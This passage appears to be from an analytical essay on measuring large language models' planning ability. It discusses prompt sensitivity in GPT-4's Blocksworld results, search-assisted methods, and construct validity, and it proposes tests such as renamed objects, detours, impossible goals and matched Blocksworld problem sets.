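A model's planning score can depend heavily on the prompt. On 261 problems that required building a single stack, GPT-4 solved 3.8% with no example and GPT-4-Turbo solved 19.1%. When the prompt taught a general rule for Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 51.3% and GPT-4-Turbo solved 37.1%. A researcher who had tried only the prompt with no example would have ranked GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of GPT-4.

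The structure of a prompt, as well as its content, can affect a model's score on planning tasks. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (2026) reports gains from prompts built on a framework of tasks, methods and knowledge that educators had used to explain procedures to students.

An outside program can raise the score much further. Hao and colleagues gave the same problems as in their GPT-4 test to LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model. With an ordinary prompt, it solved 17% of the two-action problems, 2% of the four-action ones and none of the six-action ones. They then had the model suggest actions and predict the resulting states while a program ran a search through the possibilities. The success rates rose to 100%, 88% and 42%. Overall, this method solved 64% of the problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4 working alone. However, the program also supplied the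 list of legal actions and rewarded states that met more of the goal, so the improvement was not due to LLaMA alone.

These results set a lower bound on how many problems a model can solve, but not on its ability to plan, because it may solve some problems by recalling a plan. If the prompt contains a complete strategy, the score shows that the model can follow instructions.

No one can try every prompt, so GPT-4 might always do better with one that hasn't been tested. Failed prompts are evidence against this, especially when they differ from one another. GPT-4 solved no more than 36% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems with any PlanBench prompt. But all of these prompts required a single finished plan, so the results are weak evidence about what GPT-4 could do if it were allowed to try several.

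Another option is to rely less on prompted answers and, as *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests, look for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to text. Competence and task scores can differ greatly. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that models had more linguistic competence than their scores suggested, and that instruction tuning raised the scores but changed competence little. Both studies concern language, so their findings may not apply to planning.

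Researchers could compare the probability a model gives a valid plan with the probability it gives the same plan with two actions swapped. A model that gave valid plans much higher probability would have some relevant knowledge, even if it never wrote a valid plan in the required format. This test would avoid formatting errors, but recognising a good plan is easier than finding one, and a model might give the valid version a higher probability only because it was more like the text it was trained on.

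### Is there a single ability to measure?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and produced a checklist for improving construct validity. It warns that a high score on a test with poor construct validity can be irrelevant or even misleading.

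According to AIMS's *Validity*, a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists independently of the test and differences in that quality cause the differences in scores. A correlation between the quality and the scores isn't enough.

The first condition is doubtful for planning in the broad sense. The survey *Planet* (2025) sorts planning benchmarks into seven groups, which include household tasks, web navigation, meeting schedules, puzzles and everyday to-do lists. A model could be good at breaking a dinner party into tasks and bad at mazes, and an average over the two wouldn't describe either. Lin's narrower definition helps because it describes a particular process that a model either carries out or doesn't. But that process still has parts, and Huang and colleagues needed two separate abilities to explain how models answered questions about formal planning problems.

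Renaming directly tests the second condition, and GPT-4's sharp drop in score under new names suggests that the ordinary Blocksworld score fails it. Something other than the ability to plan from stated rules must have caused most of the difference between the two scores. The ordinary score can still show which model is more likely to stack blocks correctly, but it is much less useful for comparing how well models plan.

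### Which tests would tell planning from its substitutes?

Lin's *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?* leaves the design of her proposed benchmark to the full report. The definition of planning used here suggests five tests, and researchers have already tried some of them on GPT-4.

| Test | A good general planner | Recall or a familiar rule | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Does about as well | Does much worse | 35.0% fell to 0.2% with misleading names |
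| Longer plans with the same number of blocks | Gets worse as the search gets harder | May do equally well at every length | None; number of blocks not held fixed |
| A changed rule that forces a detour | Finds another way | Repeats the usual plan | 55% on detours in small graphs; none in Blocksworld |
| Problems with no simple rule | Solves many | Mostly fails | 4% of the Game of 24 problems with chain of thought |
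| Impossible goals | Reports that no plan exists | Writes a plan anyway | None; o1-preview recognised 27% |

A model can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason if researchers use that test alone. This is easiest on the test with impossible goals. Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 declared most of the renamed problems unsolvable, although every one had a solution. It would have done very well on a test made up only of impossible goals. The self-contradictory goals in the o1 test had a different weakness, since a model could reject them without planning.

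Matched problems would close some of these loopholes. Suppose block C is on block A, and A and block B are on the table. The goal is to put A on either C or B, and the table has room for either three blocks side by side or only two, which gives four problems.

| Goal | Room on the table | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| A on C | Three blocks | Four actions, such as moving C to the table and then A onto C |
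| A on C | Two blocks | Four actions, moving C onto B and then A onto C |
| A on B | Three blocks | Four actions, moving C to the table and then A onto B |
| A on B | Two blocks | None |

All four versions have the same starting state and number of blocks, and the three solvable ones each take four actions. Putting every block on the table first works when the table has room for three blocks but fails when it has room for two. The impossible goal doesn't contradict itself, so the model has to work out which arrangements are reachable. A model that calls all four versions impossible gets three wrong.

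A model could still pass this set with a slightly better rule, such as "if the table is full, use another block". Researchers would need many sets with different changes, such as a block too heavy to go on top of another or a hand that can't pick up the same block twice in a row. No finite collection of sets can exclude every fixed rule, but each new kind of change adds another special case that a model without a planner would need, and at some point planning becomes the simpler explanation for its success.
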